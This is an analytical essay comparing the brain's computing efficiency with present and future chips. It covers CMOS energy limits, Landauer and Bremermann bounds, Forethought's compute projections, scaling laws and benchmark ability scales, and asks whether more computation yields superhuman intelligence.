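Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, separate the energy that neurons use to combine their inputs from the energy they use to send signals. They assign 0.1 watts to computation in the human cortex and 3.5 watts to communication. This agrees with Cannell that communication uses most of the energy, but it casts doubt on the upper end of his range for synapses. The cortex contains most of the brain's synapses, so 0.1 watts would not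 be enough if their work required at least one watt. Either they perform closer to 10^14 multiplications per second than 10^15, or their average precision is below eight bits.

Levy and Calvert also compare a neuron's computational efficiency with the best physically possible and find that they differ by a factor of about 10^8. This is close to the factor of 70 million that comes from dividing the brain's total power among its synaptic events.

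### Limits on the size of neurons and brains

Thinner axons would save energy and space, but evolution seems to have made them nearly as thin as they can be. Castelvecchi explains in *Faster, Smaller, Better* that a spike travels because channels in the axon's membrane open and let ions through, which changes the voltage and opens the channels next to them. The channels also open at random many times a second. In an axon of normal thickness, a stray opening has little effect because the channel closes before many ions have passed. In a much thinner axon, it would often set off a false spike that travelled the length of the fibre. Faisal, White and Laughlin calculated in 2005 that this happens below a diameter of about 0.1 micrometres, roughly the size of the thinnest axons found in nature.

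This is good evidence that evolution has pushed ion channels close to their limit, but it does not show that other materials have the same limit. Metal wires carry current without ion channels, and the narrowest wires on chips are already thinner than 0.1 micrometres.

Heat might also prevent a more compact brain. Cannell estimates that the brain is probably about ten times as wide as its synapses and wires require. But he calculates that a brain a tenth as wide would reach about 1,180 kelvins if it used the same power and lost heat only by radiation. A commenter on DaemonicSigil's reply pointed out that flowing blood cools the brain by direct contact, and argued that a smaller brain would need less power. At half the width, each wire would be half as long and use half the energy. The surface would be a quarter as large, but heat would travel only half as far to reach it, so the commenter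 concluded that the temperature would stay the same. Cannell doubted this, because a given amount of coolant can carry away only a limited amount of heat. A machine could use a colder coolant than blood, such as liquid nitrogen, but the refrigeration would also take energy.

### Efficient synapses and efficient thinking

Even if each synapse were as good a multiplier as physics permits, the brain could still be inefficient, because it might perform many multiplications that its tasks don't need. One participant in the prize discussion compared the brain to a container of gas. Predicting the motion of the particles might take 10^15 FLOP/s, with no possible shortcut, but that would not mean the gas performs 10^15 useful calculations per second. Artificial neural networks often do unneeded work too, since programmers can often remove a large share of a network's connections with little effect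 on what it does.

Cannell replied that the same is true of a badly written program on a graphics chip, yet people still rate the chip by its FLOP/s. That is a fair way to compare hardware, but the argument for superhuman machines is about what the hardware achieves. He also believes that the brain's learning methods are efficient, because they came from the same evolutionary process as its hardware, though he calls this part of his case "softer and less quantitative".

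Yudkowsky expects better methods to exist because the brain is slow. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so recognising something at a glance can take no more than about 100 sequential steps. A chip can perform a billion sequential steps a second. It can also imitate a parallel process by doing the parts one after another, while a slow parallel machine generally cannot speed up a task whose steps depend on each other. Cannell replies that speed uses energy. He estimates that a machine with the brain's design and efficiency would need 10 megawatts to run at a billion cycles per second, and that on 10 watts a large, slow memory is more useful than a small, fast one. But for tasks that suit fast sequential steps, a chip no more efficient per operation than a synapse could outperform the brain on 20 watts, because it would need fewer operations.

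## How far machines that can be built fall short of the limits

The newest AI chips perform around 10^13 simple arithmetic operations per joule. If each operation erases about 300 bits, as an ordinary eight-bit multiplier does, Landauer's limit would allow about 100,000 times as many operations per joule. Leaky transistors, long wires and trapped heat constrain chips well before Landauer's limit does. Premises 3 and 4 depend on how much of this gap engineers can close.

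### Smaller transistors

A transistor is a switch in which the voltage on one part, the gate, turns a current on or off. In CMOS, the transistor technology used in nearly all present chips, a thin insulating layer separates the gate from the current. Markov reported in 2014 that this layer had shrunk to about half a nanometre, or a few atoms. At that thickness, a few missing atoms can change how a transistor behaves, and current leaks through the layer.

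Leakage once seemed likely to stop progress. In the early 2000s, the semiconductor industry predicted in its road map that by the end of the decade chips would lose more energy to leakage than they used for switching. Manufacturers avoided this by shaping the transistor as an upright fin with the gate wrapped around it. Figures in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), a study from the research group Epoch AI, show how much this helped. If all 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100, an AI chip from 2022, leaked as much as the older flat kind, the chip would lose 520 watts without doing any work. With the leakage measured in one type of fin-shaped transistor, it would lose about 0.01 watts.

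Transistors can shrink only so far. Constantin, in *The Transistor Cliff*, cites an estimate that heat would start to flip silicon transistors at random if their gates were shorter than 4 to 5 nanometres, and expected the industry to reach that length by about 2030. Other materials might allow shorter gates. Chipmakers can also build upwards, as IBM did in the "0.7-nanometre" technology it announced in June 2026. Such names label generations of manufacturing and don't give the spacing of the transistors. Lee (2026), in *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room*, reports that IBM fits almost 100 billion transistors on a chip the size of a fingernail. If the chip's area is 1.5 square centimetres, the area per transistor is a square about 40 nanometres wide.

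IBM makes transistors on two wafers and bonds the wafers together, one above the other. The result has nearly twice the density of the company's 2021 design and up to 70 per cent better energy efficiency. IBM hopes to start production within five years but is still working on problems with thermal noise.

### Wires and memory

On a modern chip, moving data often takes more energy than calculating with it. According to Ho and colleagues, one operation on 16-bit numbers uses about 1.5 × 10^-13 joules. Sending a single bit across the chip uses four times as much, and fetching a bit from a separate memory chip more than thirty times as much. Fetching a whole 16-bit number therefore takes as much energy as about 500 operations.

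Smaller transistors need less energy to switch, but thinner wires bring no similar saving. The charge needed to send a 1 along a millimetre of wire depends little on how thin the wire is, and Ho and colleagues found no real change in it in industry reports from 2007 to 2022. Markov adds that metal wires can be fast or densely packed but not both, since thin wires have more resistance and tall ones interfere with their neighbours. Designers break up long wires with amplifiers called repeaters, which do no computation. By Markov's account, repeaters made up 50 to 80 per cent of the logic gates in high-performance chips in 2014.

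Lowering the voltage from today's typical 0.7 volts to 0.2 volts would cut the energy lost in wires twelvefold, though the circuits would run more slowly. In theory, transistors can still switch at 0.036 volts. But Ho and colleagues point out that a transistor would then carry only about four times as much current when on as when off, and they expect correcting the resulting errors to use up most of the energy saved.

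Memory has also fallen behind in speed. According to Constantin, the speed of arithmetic on chips rose 90,000-fold over twenty years, while the speed at which memory delivers data rose only 30-fold. Stacking memory chips speeds up delivery, but heat limits how high they can be stacked. Hot memory loses its data sooner, so it needs refreshing more often, which produces more heat.

The imbalance remains in the newest hardware. Nvidia says its Rubin chip, now in full production, performs 3.5 × 10^16 operations per second on 4-bit numbers, while its memory delivers 1.9 × 10^13 bytes per second. To keep the arithmetic units busy, a program has to use each 4-bit number it fetches about 900 times.

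### Heat and distance

A solid block of circuits produces heat throughout its volume but can lose it only through its surface. If the block doubles in every dimension, it produces eight times as much heat but has only four times as much surface. An H100 chip gives off 700 watts from about eight square centimetres of silicon, or 86 watts per square centimetre. A stack of a hundred such chips, cooled only from the top, would have to shed 8,600 watts per square centimetre, more than the surface of the Sun radiates. Channels of coolant between the layers would help, but they take up space and lengthen the wires.

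Heat has already changed how engineers design processors. Markov recalls that Intel cancelled a 4-gigahertz processor in 2004 because it would have needed awkward cooling. Manufacturers then mostly stopped raising clock speeds and put several slower processors on each chip. They also have to leave part of a chip, called dark silicon, switched off at any moment. Markov cites an extrapolation that 99 per cent of the chip would soon be dark.

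Distance limits speed too. An H100 runs at 1.83 billion clock cycles per second, and light travels only 16 centimetres in one cycle. Signals in a chip's wires are much slower, so they can't cross a whole chip in one cycle.

This delay underlies a 1988 result by Fisher, one of the few limits Markov considers reasonably tight. In t steps, a signal on a flat chip can reach a region with roughly t² processors. If each performs t steps, they complete roughly t³ steps in total. A task that takes a trillion steps on one processor therefore needs at least about 10,000 steps on a flat chip, however many processors the chip has. In three dimensions, the signal can reach roughly t³ processors, and the minimum falls to about 1,000 steps. These figures leave out constant factors. Markov calls bounds like Lloyd's too loose to constrain practical computers.

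### Epoch's estimate for CMOS

Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient CMOS chips could become if engineers fully optimised them. They added up the energy that one 4-bit operation uses in transistors and wires, leaving out leakage because they found it would probably be negligible. They gave each quantity a range because nobody knows its best achievable value.

| Quantity for one 4-bit operation | Range | Middle (geometric mean) |
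|---|---|---|
| Energy per transistor switch | 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 J | 1.7 × 10^-19 J |
| Transistors switched | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
| Wires charged | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
| Average length of a wire | 12.5 to 190 nm | 49 nm |
| Capacitance per metre of wire | 2 × 10^-11 to 2 × 10^-10 F | 6 × 10^-11 F |
| Voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 V | 0.24 V |

The lowest number of transistors comes from a plain 4-bit multiplier, which needs about 300. Perhaps a tenth of these switch in any one operation. The highest number allows for control circuits and other overheads, which are large in practice. If an H100 used all its transistors for 16-bit arithmetic, it would have 148,000 for each operation it performs in a cycle.

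At the middle values, the transistors and the wires each use about 5 × 10^-17 joules per operation, which would allow 9 × 10^15 operations per joule. Ho and colleagues drew values at random from the ranges many times and got a typical limit of 4.7 × 10^15. This limit is lower because a high energy value for either the transistors or the wires is enough to make the whole operation use a lot of energy.

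To compare this limit with the H100, they converted it to 16-bit numbers. The work of multiplying grows with the square of the number of digits, so they divided by 16 and got 2.9 × 10^14 operations per joule. The H100 performs 1.4 × 10^12, which leaves room for a 207-fold improvement. They put the chance that progress will stop at or before that point at 50 per cent. One standard deviation in either direction is a factor of five, so the possible improvement could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold.

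The estimate is generous in one respect, since it mostly counts the short wires inside an arithmetic unit and leaves out moving data to and from memory. It also doesn't apply to reversible, analog or optical computers, or to chips that calculate inside their memory. If chips keep improving at the rate reported in Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), they would use up the 207-fold room for improvement about 16 years after the H100, in the late 2030s.

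### The efficiency of the newest chips

Nvidia says a 100-megawatt data centre can run 40,000 Rubin chips, or one for every 2,500 watts. Dividing the chips' combined speed by the site's total power gives the efficiency at each precision. The last two columns use Ho and colleagues' limit, scaled to the same precision.

| Precision | Operations per joule, whole site | CMOS limit | Room for improvement |
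|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1.6 × 10^12 | 2.9 × 10^14 | 180-fold |
| 8-bit | 7 × 10^12 | 1.2 × 10^15 | 170-fold |
| 4-bit | 1.4 × 10^13 | 4.7 × 10^15 | 340-fold |

Rubin looks almost as far from the limit as the H100 did, but the H100's figure counts only the chip's 700 watts, whereas the Rubin figures also cover the processors, network and other equipment around the chip. The Rubin chip by itself must therefore be closer to the limit than the table suggests. All these speeds are peak rates that real programs don't reach.

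IBM's new transistors would achieve only a small part of the improvement that physical limits allow. Chips would need ten successive improvements of 70 per cent to become 200 times as efficient.

### The case that hardware gains are nearly over

In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), Tim Dettmers argues that graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, will no longer improve meaningfully. Dettmers is a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, known for making AI models run on fewer bits. He says that GPU performance for the price peaked around 2018, and that manufacturers have since relied on one-time gains, such as special circuits for multiplying blocks of numbers, faster memory, and a move from 16-bit to 8-bit and then 4-bit numbers. He thinks that going below 4 bits brings only trade-offs, and that improvements in connecting chips within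 a rack will run out in 2026 or 2027.

His physical argument about memory is that smaller transistors reduce the resources needed for arithmetic, but fetching data from a distance then takes relatively more. He says a manufacturer could easily build a chip that performs 10^19 operations per second, but no memory could supply it with data.

Prices since then do not support the claim about 2018. Epoch AI multiplies each chip's speed by the number of bits it works on, so that doubling the speed by halving the precision counts as no gain. By this measure, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49 per cent more performance each year from 2023 to the end of 2025. Most of the features on Dettmers's list were already in use by 2023, so they cannot explain much of this growth. But performance per dollar grew only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year when a new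 generation of chips arrived. These figures also measure price rather than energy, and some of the growth may come from a shift towards chips that Google and Amazon get at close to cost.

Dan Fu of the cloud company Together AI replied to Dettmers in an essay, which Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises. Fu argues that better software could get much more from existing hardware, because large training runs often use only about 20 per cent of a chip's peak speed, and running a finished model often uses less than 10 per cent. He adds that current models do not yet reflect newer chips, because developers trained them on older ones. When the two debated on the MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), Dettmers again stressed the difficulty of moving data and Fu the unused capacity.

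They are largely describing the same circuits, which sit idle while they wait for data. A programmer who can rearrange the work sees wasted capacity, while someone who thinks the work is already well arranged sees a physical bottleneck. The room for improvement that Fu describes is real but limited, because engineers can make this kind of gain only once, and going from 20 to 100 per cent utilisation gains a factor of five. The best rates Constantin reports are 60 to 75 per cent.

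Dettmers's claim that the present technology will run out of improvements is better supported. Ho and colleagues expect the same, but only after it improves roughly a hundredfold. The much larger estimates of the remaining room for improvement assume a different technology.

### Forethought's estimate, step by step

Forethought's March 2025 note considers how efficient computing could become beyond CMOS. It starts with Landauer's limit, which it rounds to 3 × 10^20 bit erasures per joule. An operation on 8-bit numbers takes in two numbers and returns one, so it discards at least eight bits. Forethought assumes ten to allow for intermediate steps, which gives a limit of 3 × 10^19 FLOP/J. It estimates that chips in 2025 achieve about 10^13 FLOP/J, which leaves room for about 6.5 orders of magnitude of improvement.

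The figure of ten erasures is the weakest input. It holds only for a multiplier built from reversible logic, and counting the losses in an ordinary multiplier's 300 gates leaves considerably less room for improvement.

| Assumption for one 8-bit operation | Most FLOP per joule | Room above 10^13 FLOP/J |
|---|---|---|
| Ten erasures at Landauer's limit (Forethought) | 3 × 10^19 | 6.5 orders of magnitude |
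| 300 gates, each erasing one bit at the limit | 10^18 | 5 |
| 300 gates, each losing one electronvolt | 2 × 10^16 | 3.3 |
| Fully optimised CMOS (Ho and colleagues) | 1.2 × 10^15 | 2.1 |

Forethought then estimates how much more energy AI chips could receive. It puts their share of the world's electricity at 0.1 to 0.3 per cent and supposes this could rise a hundredfold. It adds that solar power on Earth could increase the energy the economy captures about 3,000-fold. Multiplied together, these factors give a 300,000-fold increase, or about five orders of magnitude. Capturing all the Sun's output in space would add about nine more orders of magnitude.

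The hundredfold rise is a guess about priorities. The 3,000-fold rise is an extreme case. The world uses electricity at an average rate of about 3.4 terawatts, and 3,000 times that is about 10^16 watts. Solar panels that convert a fifth of the light falling on them would have to cover about half of the Earth's surface, oceans included, to produce that much.

Forethought assumes that a person's lifetime learning takes about 10^24 FLOP. It projected that training OpenAI's GPT-6, which did not yet exist, would take 10^29 FLOP. If each operation is equally useful in both, the model learns 100,000 times less efficiently than a person, so software could improve by at least five orders of magnitude. Better data and better algorithms than the brain's might add four to ten more, for a total of nine to fifteen, and Forethought uses the midpoint, twelve. Every step is a guess, including the assumption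 that a model's operations are as useful as a brain's. The 10^24 figure comes from multiplying an uncertain estimate of the brain's computing speed, 10^15 FLOP/s, by about thirty years.

Forethought adds the three results to get 23 orders of magnitude on Earth, or 32 with all the Sun's energy. These totals measure "effective compute", which counts halving the operations a program needs the same as doubling a chip's speed. Only the hardware and energy parts are relevant to premises 3 and 4. If AI chips now draw about 7 gigawatts, 300,000 times as much is 2 × 10^15 watts. At Forethought's limit of 3 × 10^19 FLOP/J, that would support 6 × 10^34 FLOP/s, the equivalent of 6 × 10^19 brains at 10^15 FLOP/s each. Even a single machine using all of this power at that efficiency would fall just short of the factor of 10^20 in the strong version of the argument. With the best CMOS chips, it would reach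 the equivalent of about 2 × 10^15 brains.

### Chips and brains at equal power

If a brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts, the central estimate, it achieves 5 × 10^13 FLOP/J. A data centre full of Rubin chips achieves more than a quarter of that in 4-bit arithmetic. The uncertainty about the brain's computation is much larger than this difference. If 10^13 FLOP/s is enough to match a brain, the data centre is already 28 times as efficient as the brain. If it takes 10^17, the brain achieves 5 × 10^15 FLOP/J, slightly above Ho and colleagues' limit for CMOS.

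The comparison also depends on precision. Four bits are enough for much of what AI models do. Nvidia's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* reports that the language model DeepSeek-R1 stayed within about 1 per cent of its 8-bit test scores after conversion to 4-bit numbers. Some synapses have been measured at about five bits, which suggests that the brain may not need much more. But if matching the brain takes 16-bit arithmetic, the chips are 30 times behind. If they also run at only 20 per cent of peak speed, they fall behind by another factor of five.

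Memory traffic may matter more than either. A synapse stores its strength where the brain uses it, whereas a chip usually has to fetch the number from memory. At Ho and colleagues' figure for memory, fetching one 4-bit number for each of 10^14 synaptic events per second would use 2,000 watts, a hundred times the power of the whole brain. Chips avoid most of this fetching by using each number for many tasks at once, which suits a service with many users better than a single mind.

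Memory capacity is another problem. One Rubin chip has the arithmetic speed of 35 brains at the central estimate, but its 288 gigabytes of memory could hold the strengths of only 0.6 per cent of a brain's 10^14 synapses, at 4 bits each. Storing all of them would take about 174 chips. Nobody knows whether a machine needs one number per synapse to match a person.

### Why machines do not need the brain's efficiency

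Evolution had to build a brain that an animal could feed. Dettmers argues that the human brain cannot grow any larger because a pregnant woman could not take in enough energy for herself and a child with a bigger brain. A machine connected to a power station has no such constraint. In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the largest operating AI data centre, Colossus 2, supplied its computers with 946 megawatts, enough to run about 47 million human brains.

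A site with this much power and the efficiency of Rubin chips would perform 1.3 × 10^22 4-bit operations per second. At 20 per cent of peak speed, it would match 2.6 million brains at 10^15 FLOP/s each, or 26,000 at 10^17. It would match little more than one brain only if every neuron needs its own deep network, for a total of 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s per brain. Memory allows fewer brains than the central estimate for arithmetic does. The site's roughly 380,000 chips could store the synapses of about 2,200 brains at 4 bits per synapse, though identical copies of a mind could share one set.

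The modest version of the argument requires a machine that exceeds one brain by a factor of a thousand. By nearly all of these counts, a data centre of a size that already exists does so with today's chips. It also avoids the problem of removing heat from a compact block, because its chips can be spread over a large area.

Spreading a machine out slows communication between its parts, but the brain's signals are slow as well. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres per second, so crossing 15 centimetres of brain takes at least 1.5 milliseconds. Light in an optical fibre travels a kilometre in about 0.005 milliseconds. Even with some delay in the network equipment, a message can cross a data centre sooner than a signal can cross a brain.

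## Whether more computation means more intelligence

Physics cannot settle premise 5, which holds that more computation, suitably programmed, yields more intelligence. Kurzweil never claimed that it could. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a critical summary of the 2005 book, quotes him calling hardware capacity "necessary but not sufficient" and the software "even more critical".

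He planned to get that software by studying the brain. Scanner resolution was doubling every year, databases of brain scans were growing about as fast, and he expected working models of brain regions to follow closely. He thought the task manageable because a region can be easier to describe than its parts. For example, a few formulas describe a circuit that multiplies two numbers, although the physics of each transistor in it is complicated. He expected a thousand dollars to buy hardware matching one brain by about 2020, and the software to arrive about ten years later.

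AI Impacts objects that Kurzweil never measures this growth of understanding in years or compares it with the growth of hardware. In *One Half an Argument*, an essay for Edge, he estimates that programmers' productivity in ordinary programming doubles about every six years, while the computing power that a dollar buys doubles about every year. At those rates, productivity would grow 16-fold over 24 years, and computing power per dollar would grow about 16-million-fold.

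AI developers mostly used a different method. They train a network by repeatedly adjusting its millions or billions of internal numbers until its outputs fit a huge collection of examples. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) call such systems "grown, not crafted", because engineers understand the training process but not much of how the resulting system works inside. Training uses computation to produce the program, so more hardware can supply part of the software that Kurzweil expected to come from neuroscience.

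### Bremermann's argument against brute force

The strongest reason to doubt premise 5 is the one for which Bremermann worked out his limit. Many hard problems amount to finding the best combination of yes-or-no choices, and each additional choice doubles the number of combinations. Thirty choices give about a billion combinations, which a computer can check one by one. Three hundred give 2 × 10^90. With his ceiling of 10^93 bits for an Earth-sized computer, Bremermann treated 300 choices as already out of reach. (By his own figures, at one bit per combination, the planet would finish in about 50 million years. The first number of choices to exceed 10^93 combinations is 309.)

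Computer scientists call a problem transcomputational if it requires processing more than 10^93 bits. Even a problem that looks small can be transcomputational. A picture made of 100 by 100 squares, each black or white, has about 10^3000 possible patterns.

The same arithmetic applies to Kurzweil's ratios. Suppose checking one combination takes one calculation. In one second, a brain at 10^16 cps could check every combination of 53 binary choices, because 2^53 is about 10^16. The cold computer, at 10^42 cps, could check every combination of 139. Doing 10^26 times as many calculations therefore extends an exhaustive search by only 86 choices, less than one row of the 100-by-100 picture.

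| Increase in computation | Extra yes-or-no choices | Extra moves ahead in chess, at 30 legal moves per position |
|---|---|---|
| A thousandfold | 10 | 2 |
| A millionfold | 20 | 4 |
| 10^20 (strong version) | 66 | 13 |
| 10^26 (cold computer and brain) | 86 | 17 |
| 5 × 10^34 (ultimate laptop and brain) | 115 | 23 |

Bremermann wrote that for problems of this kind "present day computers are about as fast as they ever will be". The fastest machines of 1962 performed about a million operations per second. The largest AI data centre would perform about 10^22 per second at the efficiency of Nvidia's Rubin chips. That increase of sixteen orders of magnitude would let an exhaustive search cover only 53 more yes-or-no choices in the same time.

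He also tested whether trial and error could do better if it imitated evolution. The simplest method changes one choice at a time and keeps every improvement, but it gets stuck when progress requires two changes at once. In his smallest example, a pair of choices scores half a point when both are 0, no points when only one is 1, and one point when both are 1, so a search that starts with both at 0 never leaves. Bremermann and a programmer, S. Salaff, then tried combining several partial solutions, as sexual reproduction does. On one class of cost-minimising problems, this worked with four variables but broke down with eight. R. M. Friedberg had tried to evolve a very simple computer program, which took a thousand times longer than pure chance would have.

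Bremermann left open the possibility that machines would solve such problems. He expected progress to come from heuristics, which are methods or rules that eliminate unpromising possibilities before the search reaches them.

### Ways round an exhaustive search

*Transcomputational Problems*, a blog post on the theory of computing, tries to explain why Bremermann's limit "is not a limit". One of its examples is the first program by Steve Wozniak, later a co-founder of Apple, which was meant to move a knight around a chessboard so that it visited every square once. His first version tried every possible move at each step, and before running it he realised that it would take about 10^25 years. A computer 10^26 times as fast would have finished in about five weeks. But always moving to the square with the fewest onward moves, a rule published in 1823, usually produces a tour at the first attempt,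 and a patient person can follow the rule by hand.

The gap is even larger for testing whether a number is prime. Checking a 200-digit number by dividing it by everything up to its square root would take about 10^100 divisions, which is transcomputational. Modern tests take a fraction of a second on a laptop. Programmers can also accept a nearly optimal answer or exploit special structure in the cases people actually need to solve.

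Some problems have no such workaround. The same post describes Larry Stockmeyer's proof that a circuit would need more gates than there are atoms in the observable universe to correctly evaluate every formula in a certain class of logical formulas short enough to fit in eight lines of text. A small program might still handle every formula that anyone is likely to write down.

The "no free lunch" theorems show that no search method beats blind guessing when the results are averaged over all possible problems. Culberson, in *On the Futility of Blind Search*, argues that these theorems restrict search methods much less than the standard conjectures of complexity theory do. Real problems are not a random sample of all possible ones, so a method can do well by suiting the problems that occur. The complexity conjectures, however, concern familiar tasks such as finding the best possible timetable.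 If they are true, no fast method solves every case of those tasks.

The human brain can do a lot without exhaustive search. People recognise a face in a coarse black-and-white picture at a glance, although the brain could never go through 10^3000 patterns. Bremermann's argument rules out using extra computation for exhaustive search on this scale, but leaves open how much a machine could gain by using that computation as a brain does.

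### Speed, copies, size and longer reasoning

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways for a mind to exceed human intelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, summarises them. A speed superintelligence does what a person does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. A quality superintelligence can do things that people in practice cannot, much as people can do things that other animals cannot.

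Speed is the easiest advantage to quantify. Transistors switch much faster than neurons fire. Yudkowsky and Soares calculate that a machine could think 10,000 times as fast as a person, even if imitating one neural spike took a thousand transistor operations in a row. At that speed, it would do a year of a person's thinking in 53 minutes and hear human speech at about one word per hour.

This calculation assumes enough hardware to imitate all the neurons in parallel, and it does not account for the distance signals must travel. A signal needs 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain. At 10,000 times the speed, it would have to cross in 0.15 microseconds. Light in an optical fibre travels 30 metres in that time, so a mind that fast would have to fit inside a large room.

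Copying a mind is simpler than speeding it up, but many tasks are hard to split among copies. The reading-group guide gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person sped up tenfold would find it in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching separately would save much less time. If a twentieth of the work on a project must be done one step at a time, any number of copies can finish it at most twenty times as fast as one copy could.

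Readers of the guide disagreed about how badly this affects science. One counted important discoveries on four published lists and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists rose by about the same factor. That would mean additional researchers add almost nothing. Others replied that early researchers had already made the easy discoveries. A physicist who worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, said each publishable experiment had to be far more complicated than the last. Such lists are also poor evidence, since their compilers may pick a similar number of highlights from every period. But both views imply that a thousand copies of a good scientist would produce much less than a thousand times the science.

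Larger models might improve the quality of thinking. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that quality matters more than quantity, because one human chess player can beat any number of trained monkeys working together. They doubt that human thinking is close to the best possible. Most people struggle to multiply three-digit numbers in their heads despite having billions of neurons, and everyone is prone to systematic errors, such as looking harder for flaws in unwelcome arguments. Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of superintelligence applies only to problems that leave room to improve on human performance, which excludes noughts and crosses because no mind can beat a competent player.

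A machine can also use more computation on each question by working through many intermediate steps before it answers. This kind of reasoning most resembles ordinary human effort, and it has become a standard feature of AI models since 2024.

### From scaling laws to a scale of ability

The first systematic evidence on larger models came from scaling laws. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and his colleagues found that a language model's errors in predicting the next piece of text fall smoothly as the model, its training data and its computation grow. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised the recipe. They concluded that developers should increase the size of the model and the amount of data in equal proportion, which became known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained. They fitted a formula of this form:

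L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

L is the prediction error, N is the number of adjustable numbers in the model, and D is the amount of text. E is the error that remains however large the model is, because language is partly unpredictable. When developers divide computation between N and D in the best way, the rest of the error shrinks roughly in proportion to computation to the power −0.15, so halving it takes about ninety times as much computation.

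By this formula, the strong version's factor of 10^20 in computation would give about ten halvings. Computation is proportional to N times D, so the training text would also have to grow by a factor of about 10^10. If today's largest collections hold some 10^13 words, training would require about 10^23. Ten billion people each speaking 15,000 words a day would take nearly two million years to say that many.

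Prediction error is also a poor guide to what a model can do. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put ability itself on a single scale. Any one test soon becomes too easy to separate the best models, so they combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. They gave each model m an ability C and each test b a difficulty D and a slope α, and fitted them to

score = σ(α(C − D))

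where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50 per cent. GPT-4, from March 2023, comes out at 1.60, and GPT-5, a leading model when they wrote, at 2.65.

The abilities of the leading models rose in a roughly straight line, by about 0.55 units a year. To interpret these units, the researchers compared them with time horizons, which measure how long a person needs for the tasks a model can complete. Each year's gain corresponds to tasks more than seven times as long. Some models did better on programming tests or worse on image tests than the scale predicted, because a single number cannot capture every ability.

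A rough calculation connects this line to computation. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the training computation of notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. *But won't we run out of data*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, quotes an estimate that better methods halved the computation needed for a given result every eight months, or 2.8-fold a year. Together, these give a twelvefold increase in effective computation each year, so a tenfold increase raises ability by about half a unit. A millionfold increase would then add about three units, or three times the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and a 10^20-fold increase would add about ten.

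The line is not reliable that far out. Ten more units would correspond to tasks that take a person over a trillion years, and such tasks have no clear meaning. The estimate also attributes all of the improvement to computation used in training, although newer models also use more computation when they answer.

The scale shows roughly how much models gain from reasoning for longer. GPT-4o, which answers without a long chain of reasoning, scores 1.77, and o1 on its high setting, which reasons at length, scores 2.28. The smaller versions, GPT-4o-mini and o1-mini, differ by almost the same amount. Half a unit is about a year of progress at the usual rate. Part of the gap must come from how OpenAI trained the o1 models to reason, so the gap is an upper estimate of the gain from the additional steps.

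### Separating computation from better methods

If better methods produced most of the gains, larger computers contributed less. An earlier study had estimated that improved methods made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify the inventions responsible. They removed modern features from a small language model one at a time and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same error. Most features reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the measured features reduced it 7.9-fold, less than the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying their separate effects, because the improvements partly overlap.

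The missing gains appear to depend on scale. The transformer, introduced in 2017 and now used in nearly all language models, replaced an older design called the LSTM. The modern transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM to reach a fairly high level of error. At a lower level of error, which takes more computation to reach, the advantage grew to 29-fold. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that it would be about 77-fold at the amounts of computation developers used in 2017.

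By their reconstruction, methods improved 3,360-fold over the whole period at the scale of 2023 models. The change to transformers accounts for a factor of 352, and the change to Chinchilla scaling for another 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88 per cent of the total improvement. The experiments used models with fewer than 30 million adjustable numbers, far smaller than commercial ones, so the result depends on a long extrapolation.

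If it is right, computation and software complement each other. A better method may show most of its value only on a large machine, so developers with small machines may never notice how good it is. This makes premise 5 more plausible, since extra hardware also makes some better software worth using. It also means that multiplying a hardware factor by a fixed software factor won't give a result that holds at every scale. Forethought, which adds up factors of this kind, accepts that diminishing returns could slow progress long before it reaches physical limits.

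### Data, experiments and an unpredictable world

*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, an essay by a writer with a doctorate in computational neuroscience, argues that other shortages will limit AI before a lack of computation does. A person with an IQ of 150 who grew up in a rainforest would know a great deal about plants but would not discover quantum physics. The writer argues that a model that has absorbed most of what people have written must likewise wait for new knowledge, which comes slowly from experiments. Simulations cannot replace experiments because simulations contain only what their programmers already know. The writer expects AI to level off at about the ability of a very intelligent person who remembers everything humanity has recorded.

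Text is probably the weakest of these limits. A person who hears 15,000 words a day has heard only about 10^8 by the age of twenty, a hundred-thousandth of a large training set. If *If Anyone Builds It* is right that this proves learning from far less text is possible, a shortage of text would delay progress only until someone found a better method. The essay's author replies in the comments that evolution may have done much of the learning in advance, so that a newborn brain is like a trained network that needs only adjustment. That would weaken the comparison, but earlier training could give a machine a similar start.

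Experiments are a more serious constraint, as Yudkowsky and Soares partly concede on the website for their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The page *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* compares research to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip to 72 minutes, which makes it only 2.5 times as fast. No vehicle could make it more than three times as fast, because the shopping still takes an hour. In the same way, minds that think a thousand times faster would not produce technology a thousand times faster.

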